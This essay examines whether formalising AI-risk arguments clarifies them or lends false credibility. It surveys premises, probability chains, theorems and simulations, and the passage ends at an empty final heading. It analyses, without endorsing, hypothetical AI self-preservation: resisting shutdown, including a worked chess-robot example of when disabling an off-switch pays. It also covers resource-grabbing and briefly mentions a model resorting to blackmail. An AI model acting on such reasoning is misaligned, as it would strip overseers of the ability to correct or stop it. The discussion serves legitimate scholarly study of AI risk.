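# Does Formalising Arguments about AI Risk Clarify Them or Lend Them Unearned Credibility?

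## What it means to formalise an argument about AI risk

Researchers in computer science and philosophy have argued for decades that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction. Most of their arguments began informally, in ordinary prose that relies on the reader to understand the terms and follow the steps. Later writers formalised many of them, which means they defined the terms and restated the steps so that anyone can check them by rule. The result may be a list of premises, a set of probabilities, a theorem or a computer program. Some researchers hold that formalisation exposes hidden assumptions and makes mistakes easier to find. Others hold that it only puts guesses into symbols, which impress readers and put off critics.

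A small example of formalising starts from the argument that a capable AI system with almost any goal would resist shutdown, because it can do nothing for its goal while it is off. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) illustrated this with a chess-playing robot, which he said would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) shortens the argument: if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, then it should try to stay on. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, although members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face and screaming.

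### The informal arguments

Resistance to shutdown is one case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, such as survival and keeping their present goals, because these raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests a felt urge, and he compared the tendencies to filing a tax return, which people do for good reasons but without any drive.

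He also qualified the claim about survival, which applies only to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Such an agent has a reason to survive "to some degree", but other reasons may outweigh it. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

A system that resists shutdown is a danger mainly when its operators have cause to shut it down. The wider argument therefore depends on AI being misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ from what its designers intended. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises the usual reason for expecting this: people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal,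 so greater intelligence need not bring better goals.

The remaining step is to explain why the operators would lose. Writers often do this by appealing to the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than itself. Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left implicit the need for this process to repeat, with each system building a more capable successor. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not intend the argument as a warning.

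### One argument in four forms

Written as numbered premises, the shutdown argument might go like this:

1. A capable AI system takes any available action that it recognises as making its goal more likely to succeed.
2. For almost any goal, preventing shutdown makes the goal more likely to succeed.
3. The system recognises this, and has some action available that would prevent shutdown.
4. Therefore a capable AI system with almost any goal will prevent its own shutdown.

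The same material can become a chain of conditional probabilities. Let G be the event that the system has a goal reaching into the future, R that it recognises shutdown as an obstacle, M that it has the means to prevent shutdown, and A that it uses them. The probability that all four happen is

P(G) × P(R | G) × P(M | G, R) × P(A | G, R, M),

where the bar means "given that". Suppose someone puts the four values at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The product is about 0.25. A colleague who agrees on everything except the last step, and puts that at 0.1, gets under 0.04. The numbers here are invented, and in practice they are seldom frequencies that anyone has counted. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning prose about AI risk into probability models, treats them as degrees of rational belief, and the chapter takes as its main example the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise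 estimate of existential risk. Splitting a claim up in this way is probability decomposition. It also changes the conclusion, from "the system will resist" to a figure for how likely that is.

A theorem needs a model, and the model can be very small. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro had already described the chess robot in terms of expected utility. Futures in which the robot is unplugged contain no won games, so they score low. To generalise this, let S be the set of final outcomes the system can bring about if it stays on, and let S_off be the set that can come about if it is switched off. Assume that S contains everything in S_off. Now choose any utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the goal. The highest number in a set is never lower than the highest number in a part of that set. So for every possible goal, the best outcome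 available if the system stays on is at least as good as the best one available if it is switched off, and it is strictly better unless one of the top-scoring outcomes lies in S_off. This proof takes one line, but Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved much more elaborate theorems in the same spirit.

A simulation replaces the proof with a program. For example, suppose a robot plays one game of chess a day and wins half of them. At the end of each day there is a 5 per cent chance that someone unplugs it for good. The robot can instead spend its first day disabling the switch, missing that day's game, and then no one can unplug it. Over 100 days, a robot that leaves the switch alone plays about 20 games on average and wins about 10, while one that disables it plays 99 and wins about 50. A program that ran both policies many thousands of times would produce averages close to these. This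 case is simple enough to work out by hand, and simulation is useful only for models that are too complicated for that.

Even so, unlike the one-sentence version, the toy case puts a number on Bostrom's proviso that the goal must extend some way into the future. If the robot counts only the first seven days, it does very slightly better by leaving the switch alone (6.03 games on average against 6). If it counts eight days or more, it does better by disabling the switch. That threshold applies only to this imaginary robot.

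### Valid derivations and true conclusions

An argument is valid when no situation could make all its premises true and its conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The numbered argument above is valid, but this does little to establish its conclusion, because the first premise is doubtful as it stands. An action can improve the chances of success and still be a poor choice, since a better one may be available, or operators who catch the robot tampering with its switch may scrap it.

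Critics of the case for AI risk need the distinction as much as its defenders do. Swoboda and colleagues formalised the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One premise lists effects of that talk, such as more hype and investment in AI. Another is that if the talk has those effects, it distracts from real harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues disputed the listed effects. They argued that nobody had shown that the talk caused the investment, and that the success of ChatGPT explains both more simply.

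The other three forms have similar gaps. Someone can correctly multiply probabilities that were badly guessed, and a program can run without errors on assumptions that never hold. With theorems, the gap lies in the bridge principles, which are statements that link a term in the formal model to something in the world. This gap is easier to miss because mathematicians do not usually speak of a theorem as having doubtful premises.

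In the small theorem above, the bridge principle is "S_off stands for what can happen after the operators cut the power". The proof does not depend on this principle. Every line would still hold if S_off stood instead for the results open to a chess player who has resigned. Checking the proof therefore cannot check the bridge principle.

One can also challenge the theorem's assumption that a system that stays on could reach every outcome that might follow its shutdown. Operators who switch a system off may repair and restart it, and the repaired system may achieve things for the original goal that the faulty one never could. In that case, S does not contain S_off, so the theorem is still true but does not apply.

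### Demands for rigour and attempts to meet them

For a long time, Good's idea received little academic attention. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) observed that the discussion had taken place mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops, and suggested that its speculative nature had kept academics away. To remedy this, he set out the argument as premises and conclusions so that, he wrote, one can see exactly what an opponent has to deny and the consequences of denying it.

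Chalmers defined AI as machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's, AI+ as machine intelligence greater than the most intelligent human's, and AI++ as machine intelligence that exceeds the most intelligent human's by at least as much as that human's exceeds a mouse's. He argued that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after; and that there will therefore be AI++ before too long. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualified each claim with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He did not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that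 would have made the conclusion nearly empty. He also noted that the whole argument assumes intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared across systems.

Critics could now object to particular lines of the argument. Prinz (2013) questioned the rider, pointing out that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputed the growth from one generation of machines to the next, calling the assumptions behind it scientifically implausible. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, though the published paper defines all three.

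Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will arrive, which leaves open whether it would destroy humanity. People around the Singularity Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, held that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had once held the title of Director of Research at the institute. In October 2010 he complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for this view anywhere, and he asked readers to send him a link if one existed (Goertzel, 2010).

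Failing that, he built one himself from four claims he had often heard:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them may soon drift into something with no regard for people.
- An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself suddenly and massively, with humans helpless to stop it.
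- Such a takeoff, unless it starts from a provably friendly design, will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest. In the terms used above, he granted the argument something close to validity but denied that it was sound.

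He was asking for a clear argument, and he doubted that a proof would help. He wrote that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions, and that even a proof that a system would achieve some precise goal G might be useless, because nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of safety into a G. He did not use the term, but he was objecting to a missing bridge principle.

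The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went on to look for more formal treatments. In 2013 it released *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page report in which its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked how little anyone had done to formalise Good's thesis. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) then proved theorems about instrumental convergence in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides a universe into regions. An agent spends resources on actions in each region, some actions yield new resources, and the agent picks whichever plan leads to the final state it values most. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region, can harvest that region without a net loss of resources at any step, and could use the proceeds to do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan harvests the region.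 The result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than anything at stake in the region.

In the paper's example, each region is a string of bits, and the agent can burn a bit for energy or use energy to flip one. It aims to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. In a region it does not value, it burns every bit, or every bit but one, as long as enough 0s elsewhere need flipping. The paper then places humanity in such a region. The model shows what the physicist Frank Tipler would have to prove to support his claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. Abundance elsewhere is not enough, and he would have to show that stripping the human region uses more resources than it yields.

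Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their results bear on real AI "insofar as these simple models apply to reality", and noted that physical space has no walls between regions and that no real system can literally maximise expected utility. They still concluded that powerful AI systems are likely to have incentives both to amass resources and to preserve themselves, although their theorems concern only resources. In their model, the agent is outside its universe, so nothing can switch it off. The paper suggests representing the agent's death as a state after which its actions have no effect, but calls this device "somewhat ad hoc" and proves nothing with it. The formal work of 2016 therefore added little to the prose argument about the chess robot and its switch.

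The stated purpose of the paper was "putting mathematical weight behind those intuitive claims". Adding weight can mean improving the argument, by removing an ambiguity with a definition or showing with a derivation that the conclusion follows. It can also mean making people believe the argument more. The debate over formalisation is about whether it does either, and it can do one without the other. Someone who doubted that Omohundro's conclusion about resources followed from his assumptions has a reason to change their mind after reading the theorems. But the theorems give no evidence that real AI systems resemble the model, and the mathematics may still sway readers who doubted that.

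## The case that formalising clarifies

One defence of formalisation starts from the claim that anyone who makes predictions already relies on a model. In *Why Model?*, the simulation researcher Joshua Epstein (2008) argued that this is true even of someone who just imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold. If the model is not written down, its assumptions are hidden, nobody has checked that they are consistent, and nobody knows what follows from them. Epstein therefore sees the only choice as between explicit and implicit models, and when people ask whether he can validate his, he replies, "Can you validate yours?" The argument applies to optimists about AI as much as to pessimists. Someone who expects no disaster because operators could always pull the plug is also relying on a model of how operators and machines would behave.

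Epstein listed several things that people can do with an explicit model but not with a mental picture: replicate its results, fit it to data where data exist, and vary its assumptions over a wide range to see which ones matter (sensitivity analysis). With a 5 per cent daily chance that someone unplugs the chess robot, disabling the switch was worthwhile once the robot's goal covered eight days. At 1 per cent the threshold is 15 days, and at 0.1 per cent it is 46 days. A fifty-fold fall in the daily danger therefore raises the threshold only about sixfold, so rarely using the switch may do less than operators hope to stop a robot from disabling it.

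Not all of these benefits carry over to AI catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to fit a model to. Epstein himself wrote that models can make policy judgements more considered but do not remove the need for them. His retort also assumes that the model someone writes down is the one they were already using. An engineer with long experience of failing machinery may have good grounds for unease that she cannot put into equations. If she writes down something simpler, her colleagues can check it, but it will not quite be her view.

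### Two senses of "intelligence"

Defenders also claim that formalisation traces a disagreement to a particular premise, as Chalmers hoped when he numbered the steps of the singularity argument. The AMTAIR project, which converts written arguments about AI risk into probability models, has a similar aim, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has defended formal reasoning in the dispute over counting arguments. A small and clear example needs neither probabilities nor theorems. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the standard case for AI risk to two premises and a conclusion:

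1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon thought both premises were true under the right reading of "intelligence", but that the right reading differed from one premise to the other. In the singularity claim, superintelligence means more of what humans have, an intellect that outdoes people in virtually every domain. They called this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means skill at finding the means to a given goal, which they called instrumental intelligence. Once they marked the two senses with the subscripts *g* and *i*, the premises no longer shared a term that could link them. If this is right, the argument equivocates,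 meaning that it looks valid only because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

Müller and Cannon then tried to repair the argument by using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis needs a new defence. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, including on ethical grounds, and a system that outdoes humans in virtually every domain should be able to do so too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, outperforming humans does not by itself make a system dangerous. Programs such as AlphaZero already play board games better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they cannot consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it starts to think about its electricity supply and its opponents. Müller and Cannon asked why a system that can consider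 those things would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

They illustrated the point with an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++, which is supposed to be able to think that it cannot win at Go if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. They found this distinction arbitrary and concluded that nobody had yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI. They added that they might be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do serious damage anyway.

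In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In his view, the program can entertain every thought on the list but will not accept all of them as true. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, and the thought about killing humans may also be false. If "utility" means games of Go won, then killing everyone while winning just as many games has a utility of exactly zero. If "utility" means something else, such as pleasure minus suffering, the program can recognise that the claim is true and still give it no weight, since its only goal is to win at Go.

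Häggström gave a similar account of why a system would rarely change its final goal. To judge whether another goal is better, it needs a standard, and the only one it has is its present goal. An AI that wants paperclips will consider whether switching to ecosystem preservation would produce more paperclips, and usually it would not. But he allowed for exceptions. The AI would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and promised it a mountain of them if it agreed.

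Häggström considered whether an AI that makes paperclips might come to see that ecosystems matter more. He answered that such an AI would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it presupposes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind. He wrote that his defence would fail if three things were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He doubted that all three were true but did not rule it out.

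The exchange left the question of AI risk open, but it turned a dispute about machines into one about whether moral knowledge exists and motivates everyone who has it. Philosophers have debated that for centuries, and someone with a settled view on it can now tell what that view implies for the argument about AI. Häggström disagreed with Müller and Cannon's verdict but thought their kind of analysis could bring "valuable clarity".

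The numbered version also makes it easy to see how little the argument concludes. The orthogonality thesis is only that any goal *can* go with high intelligence, so it doesn't indicate how often a dangerous one would. Häggström took "existential risk" in the conclusion to mean a probability above zero. His own estimate was about 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but he referred readers to a book for his reasons.

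### Gödel's axioms in a theorem prover

Another fault that formalisation can expose is a contradiction among the premises. The best example comes from theology. The logician Kurt Gödel left a short argument for the existence of God, written in modal logic, which adds symbols for "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary logic. He took as basic the idea of a "positive" property and laid down axioms for it. The logician Dana Scott made a version of his own, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, put that version through several computer programs. In outline, it goes like this:

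- For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. It follows that for every positive property, something could have it.
- A God-like being is one with every positive property, and being God-like is itself positive. So there could be a God-like being.
- An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its properties. A thing has "necessary existence" if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. Necessary existence is positive, and positive properties are necessarily positive.
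- Therefore there must be a God-like being.

Two theorem provers, LEO-II and Satallax, derived the theorems automatically. Another program, Nitpick, confirmed that the axioms and definitions are consistent. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo also worked through the proof in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows by rule.

Gödel's own notes differ slightly, in that his definition of an essence leaves out the requirement that the thing actually has the property. Commentators had taken this for an oversight, but it makes his axioms contradict each other. Nothing could have an impossible property, such as being different from oneself, so it is trivially true that anything with that property would have every other property too. By Gödel's definition, the impossible property is therefore an essence of everything. For a thing to have necessary existence, there would then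 have to be something different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But the axioms also imply that something could have necessary existence, because it is a positive property and every positive property is one that something could have. Anything can be derived from contradictory axioms, including that there is no God.

Gödel's ontological argument had been well known since the early 1970s, but nobody noticed the contradiction in its axioms until the program LEO-II found it in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that it then took them a long time to understand the program's refutation. Scott had added a missing clause while transcribing Gödel's notes, and according to *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), this small change kept the axioms in his version consistent.

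Consistent axioms can still have consequences that few people would accept. Scott's imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result listed in the proof summary in TPTP's *The Ontological Argument*. If it rained in Vienna this morning, for example, it could not have been dry. Logicians call this modal collapse, and anyone who finds it absurd has to reject at least one axiom. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, proved the results again in a different proof assistant and recorded which assumptions each proof uses. The necessary existence of God and modal collapse can both be proved in a weaker modal logic than the usual one, so switching to that logic does not avoid the collapse.

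The publicity was much less careful. A press release, Freie Universität Berlin's *Independent Confirmation for Gödel's "Proof" of Existence of God* (2013), announced that the two researchers had verified the logical correctness of Gödel's proof. They had verified Scott's version, and their own summary stated that the axioms would be inconsistent without the extra clause. Die Welt ran the headline "Scientists Prove Existence of God". In Der Spiegel, *Holy Logic* (Knight, 2013) called the God angle a red herring, but it also carried a headline about computer scientists who "prove" that God exists. First Things (2013) wrote that the scientists admitted trying to grab headlines. Benzmüller later complained that many reports had poorly conveyed what the work had and had not achieved. People who distrust formalisation can fairly cite this episode, because the headlines presented a check of the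 derivation as a proof of the conclusion.

### Sceptics' arguments and unstated premises

Formalisation can be used against any side of a debate. Müller and Cannon used it against the case for AI risk, and Swoboda and colleagues used it on popular reasons for dismissing that risk. Besides the complaint about distraction, they examined the idea that humanity will have plenty of chances to step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker expressed this idea briefly when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues restated it as a series of checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give it control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it access dangerous weapons and fail to turn it off. On this argument, people can prevent the disaster because they could intervene at each checkpoint.

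Setting out the checkpoints shows that most of them come after the superintelligence exists. Swoboda and colleagues argued that by then it might get resources by trading or hacking, and would prepare for an attempt to shut it down. The decision whether to build it comes earlier and looks more promising as a checkpoint. But it helps only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it, so someone who agrees with Pinker's remark has to defend both of those claims.

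They also examined the argument that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so people should work on those failings and need not devote many resources to AI takeover scenarios. One premise is that human frailty is a necessary condition of existential risk from AI. Swoboda and colleagues suggested a counterexample in which separate research groups each act sensibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human frailty too. But "frailty", like "intelligence", can be read narrowly or broadly, and if it covers every possible harm, the premise is trivially true and no longer gives a reason to neglect takeover scenarios.

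People who reject the arguments wrote these reconstructions, and Swoboda and colleagues said they cared less about matching anyone's exact views than about evaluating a line of thought. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Someone who writes out an opponent's premises can choose weak ones, but the opponent can at least point to a numbered premise and say it isn't theirs, which is harder to do with a loose summary.

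Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the prose of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* protects its claims from criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book with Nate Soares, who had helped to prove theorems about resource acquisition in 2016. The founders wrote that the two "do not cleanly lay out their premises" and rely on parables instead, which made it hard to write a reply. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and the chapter with the main argument for misalignment contains a dialogue between two aliens and a series of vignettes about an invented company.

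Barnett and colleagues had a stake in the matter, since their critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. They also managed to reply, though the parables made criticism more laborious. They summarised the book's thesis in two sentences: AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and once they are more powerful than humans they will kill everyone as a side effect. Then they attacked the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. They argued that natural selection can act only on genes, while AI training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so the results of training should be more predictable.

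Their point is stronger when applied to the book's evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as an AI model resorting to blackmail, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. But neither side defined "alien" or "human" drives, so each can claim the same cases.

One reader defended the book's approach in a comment, arguing that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so critics cannot reasonably demand data now and should accept logical arguments. That may be so, but an argument without data rests entirely on its premises and steps, which is a good reason to write them out.

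### Mathematics or careful statement

Very little of this clarification needed mathematics. Müller and Cannon used two subscripts, and Swoboda and colleagues used numbered sentences. Häggström used ordinary prose to point out another ambiguity, that a thought "accessible" to a system may be one the system can consider or one it will come to believe. A careful writer could have done all of this without calling it formalisation.

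A theorem prover would not have caught the ambiguity in "intelligence" either. If someone had entered the argument with a single symbol for intelligence, along with whatever extra premises the derivation needed, the program would have accepted it, because a prover cannot detect that one symbol stands for two different things. People notice the ambiguity while deciding what the symbol should mean, before any checking begins.

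The contradiction in Gödel's axioms is different, because his argument was already in symbols and many capable people studied it for about forty years without seeing the problem. Finding it took a mechanical search through the axioms' consequences as well as precise notation. The contradiction can be explained in a paragraph of plain English, but nobody had managed to write that paragraph before the search. The chess robot is a simpler example of the same thing, since few people could guess the 46 days without doing the calculation.

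The benefit of mathematics depends on where an argument is likely to go wrong. Most arguments about AI risk have few steps and vague terms, so careful definitions will usually help them more than a proof. Mathematics helps more when the terms are fixed and their consequences are too many or too intricate to follow without it. Even then, someone has to decide whether to believe the axioms, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote that this "remains a human responsibility".

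## The case that formalising lends unearned credibility

Critics of formalisation doubt that readers take this responsibility seriously. They think that even correct mathematics can make people more confident in a claim about the world than the mathematics warrants, and they have described several ways this happens. They seldom complain that the mathematics itself is wrong. Much of their evidence comes from economics, where formal models are far more common than in writing about AI risk.

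### From the proof to the world

A proof deserves more confidence than most other arguments, and readers may extend that confidence to claims the proof does not cover. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer on how citations encourage this. An author, Q, derives a result X from some assumptions, and other writers report that "Q shows that X". This should mean only that X follows from Q's assumptions, but some people start to treat X as a plausible statement about the real world.

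The small theorem about shutdown could be misreported in the same way. It says that if a system that stays on can still reach every outcome that could follow shutdown, then staying on is at least as good as shutdown for every goal. A hurried reader may shorten this to "for every goal, an AI does at least as well by staying on", which leaves out the condition. The next writer may report a proof that AI will resist shutdown, though that conclusion also requires that the system looks for its best outcome and can find it. All three statements sound equally certain. But a reader who is sure of the proof, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that everything else the argument needs is true of real systems, should give the whole argument only a 30 per cent chance of being sound.

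The mathematician Jacob Schwartz warned of a related danger in *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science* (1962). Scientists usually know that their assumptions are convenient approximations, but mathematicians turn these into axioms, take them literally, and may persuade the scientists to do the same. Schwartz added that an argument which convinces only because it is precise can lose all its force when its assumptions change slightly, while a rougher argument may survive.

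The prose argument about shutdown is rough in this way. It assumes that a system can do little for its goal while it is off, and one exception hardly matters to it, but one exception is enough to break the theorem's condition. Suppose that repairs after a shutdown make possible one outcome that the system could not have reached by staying on. Shutdown is then best for any goal that ranks this outcome first, so the claim about every goal is false. Yet if staying on leaves 999 outcomes open and shutdown adds only this one, shutdown is best in just one in a thousand of the possible rankings. A mathematician could instead prove this weaker claim about most goals. Schwartz's point was that the decision to do so has to come from outside the mathematics, from someone who knows which assumptions are only approximately true.

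### Suggestive names

A program runs the same way whatever its author calls its parts, but the names affect what people believe about it. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He accepted that programmers should name a procedure after its purpose when they know how to achieve that purpose. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything, so a researcher who called the main loop "UNDERSTAND" was assuming what he needed to show.

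McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 performs some part of understanding. Or the researcher could name it after what it does, for example "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER". Readers could then judge for themselves whether finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding. He found the same fault in Conniver, a programming language he had helped to design. It used the name "CONTEXTS" for multiple databases, which implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy.

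Nearly half a century later, Alexander Turner applied the criticism to research on AI risk in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). He had himself proved theorems about power-seeking, and he included "power-seeking" in his list of misleading terms, along with "agent", "utility", "optimal" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and a training rule adjusts it according to a score. Researchers call the score a reward, which suggests that the trained system wants it. Turner argued that reward shapes the system during training, but that the system probably will not pursue reward.

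A very simple program shows what the names contribute. In the usual vocabulary, an agent chooses between actions A and B, and p is the probability that it chooses A. Each time it chooses A, it receives a reward r and learns from it at a learning rate c:

new p = p + c × r × (1 − p)

Suppose that r is 1, c is 0.1 and p starts at 0.5, and that choosing B gives no reward and does not change p. After the agent has chosen A ten times, p is about 0.83. We might naturally say that the agent has learned to seek reward, and then easily come to worry that a smarter agent would seize control of whatever supplies the reward.

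With neutral names, the program prints A with probability p and otherwise prints B. Each time it prints A, a rule replaces p with p + c × k × (1 − p), where c and k are fixed numbers. The arithmetic is the same, so p still reaches 0.83 after ten As, but the neutral names make it easier to see that the program's behaviour depends only on p and that nothing in it compares values of k. If someone announced that printing C would bring a k of 100, a reward-seeker that understood the announcement would switch to C, but this program would keep printing As and Bs. "The agent seeks reward" is true of it only in the sense that an output becomes more frequent when a positive k follows it.

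A much larger program trained by a similar rule might come to represent k and aim at it. The new names do not rule that out, but they make clear that the formula gives no reason to believe it, so anyone who does needs a further argument.

Turner estimated that "word games" of this kind had wasted about 3,000 hours of his life. He also wrote that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to them. A version of the essay called *danger of suggestive terminology* leaves out that accusation and adds "hallucination" and "reasoning" models to the list of terms.

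### Chameleon models

Pfleiderer's essay on finance and economics, which appeared in Spanish as *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer, 2014), was mainly concerned with what people say when someone questions a model's assumptions. He had no objection to what he called bookshelf models, which show only what follows from a set of assumptions. But he thought people should check a model's assumptions against what they already know before using it to understand the world or advise a government. For example, a model in which all bidders are identical would fail this check if a government wanted advice on auctioning radio spectrum.

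A model becomes a chameleon when people present it as having implications for policy but defend it as a purely theoretical exercise when a critic questions its assumptions. Pfleiderer noted that a reasonably skilled modeller can choose assumptions that produce a wide range of results, so we can't conclude anything definitive about the world just because a model with a particular result exists. He was not accusing modellers of dishonesty, and he thought that working backwards from a result could be useful. Modigliani and Miller, for example, did important work in 1958 by identifying what has to be true for a company's mix of debt and equity not to matter.

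Defenders of a chameleon may also argue that everyone should take its result seriously until data refute it. Pfleiderer answered that economists rarely have data good enough to decide between models, so they need to discard implausible ones using what they already know. There are even fewer data on AI catastrophe, and a model of how a superintelligence would behave could remain unrefuted for as long as nobody builds one. Epstein's retort to critics, "Can you validate yours?", puts the critic's implicit model and the explicit one on the same footing, but gives no reason to believe either.

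Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems about resources could be used in this way, although they openly state their proviso about simple models. Someone might cite the theorems as proof that powerful AI will strip the Earth of resources. If a critic objected that the model puts walls between regions of space, the defender could reply that every toy model simplifies. That would be a fair defence of the theorems, but it wouldn't support the claim about the Earth. For that, the defender would have to explain why the result would still hold without the walls.

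### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Paul Romer (2015) criticised a style he called "mathiness". It mixes words and symbols, as mathematical theory does, but leaves room for slippage between them, and between theoretical and empirical statements.

Romer contrasted Robert Solow's use of the word "capital" with McGrattan and Prescott's use of "location". In Solow's growth theory, "capital" stands for a variable in the equations, figures in the national accounts, and machines and buildings that anyone can look at. McGrattan and Prescott used "location" as the name of a new input to production. The word already had a precise meaning in economic geography, but their equations were completely different, so that meaning did not carry over. Their "location" had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing observable. Yet they asserted that a country's supply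 of it is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether one more 70-year-old retiree would increase the supply as much as one more 5-year-old.

Another of Romer's examples involves a limit, the value that a quantity approaches as something else grows or shrinks without end. Lucas and Moll had a model in which growth settles at a positive rate, given an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. They offered an alternative that they called observationally equivalent, in which knowledge is bounded at first but new knowledge arrives at a very low rate, β. However low β is, the economy eventually switches to the original model and grows at the same rate. But the lower β is, the longer this takes, so at any particular date, growth is still close to zero if β is low enough. Because economists can only observe growth at particular dates, Romer concluded that the two versions look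 very different to an observer.

Equations for an intelligence explosion can have the same fault as "location". Suppose I stands for intelligence, starts at 1, and grows at a rate equal to its own square. Then I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time t = 1. The same systems could be measured on another scale, J = 1 − 1/I, which ranks them in the same order. But J equals t, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the same period. Unless some way of measuring intelligence favours I over J, the infinity comes from the choice of scale. This problem would not arise if I stood for something people can count, such as the number of chips a factory makes.

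Romer had a stake in the dispute. He favoured models in which firms have some power over prices, and his main examples of mathiness came from economists who opposed such models. He attributed their style to academic politics, but his examples do not establish their motives. Whatever the motives were, readers can check the gap between the symbols and the conclusions for themselves.

### Replies to the critics

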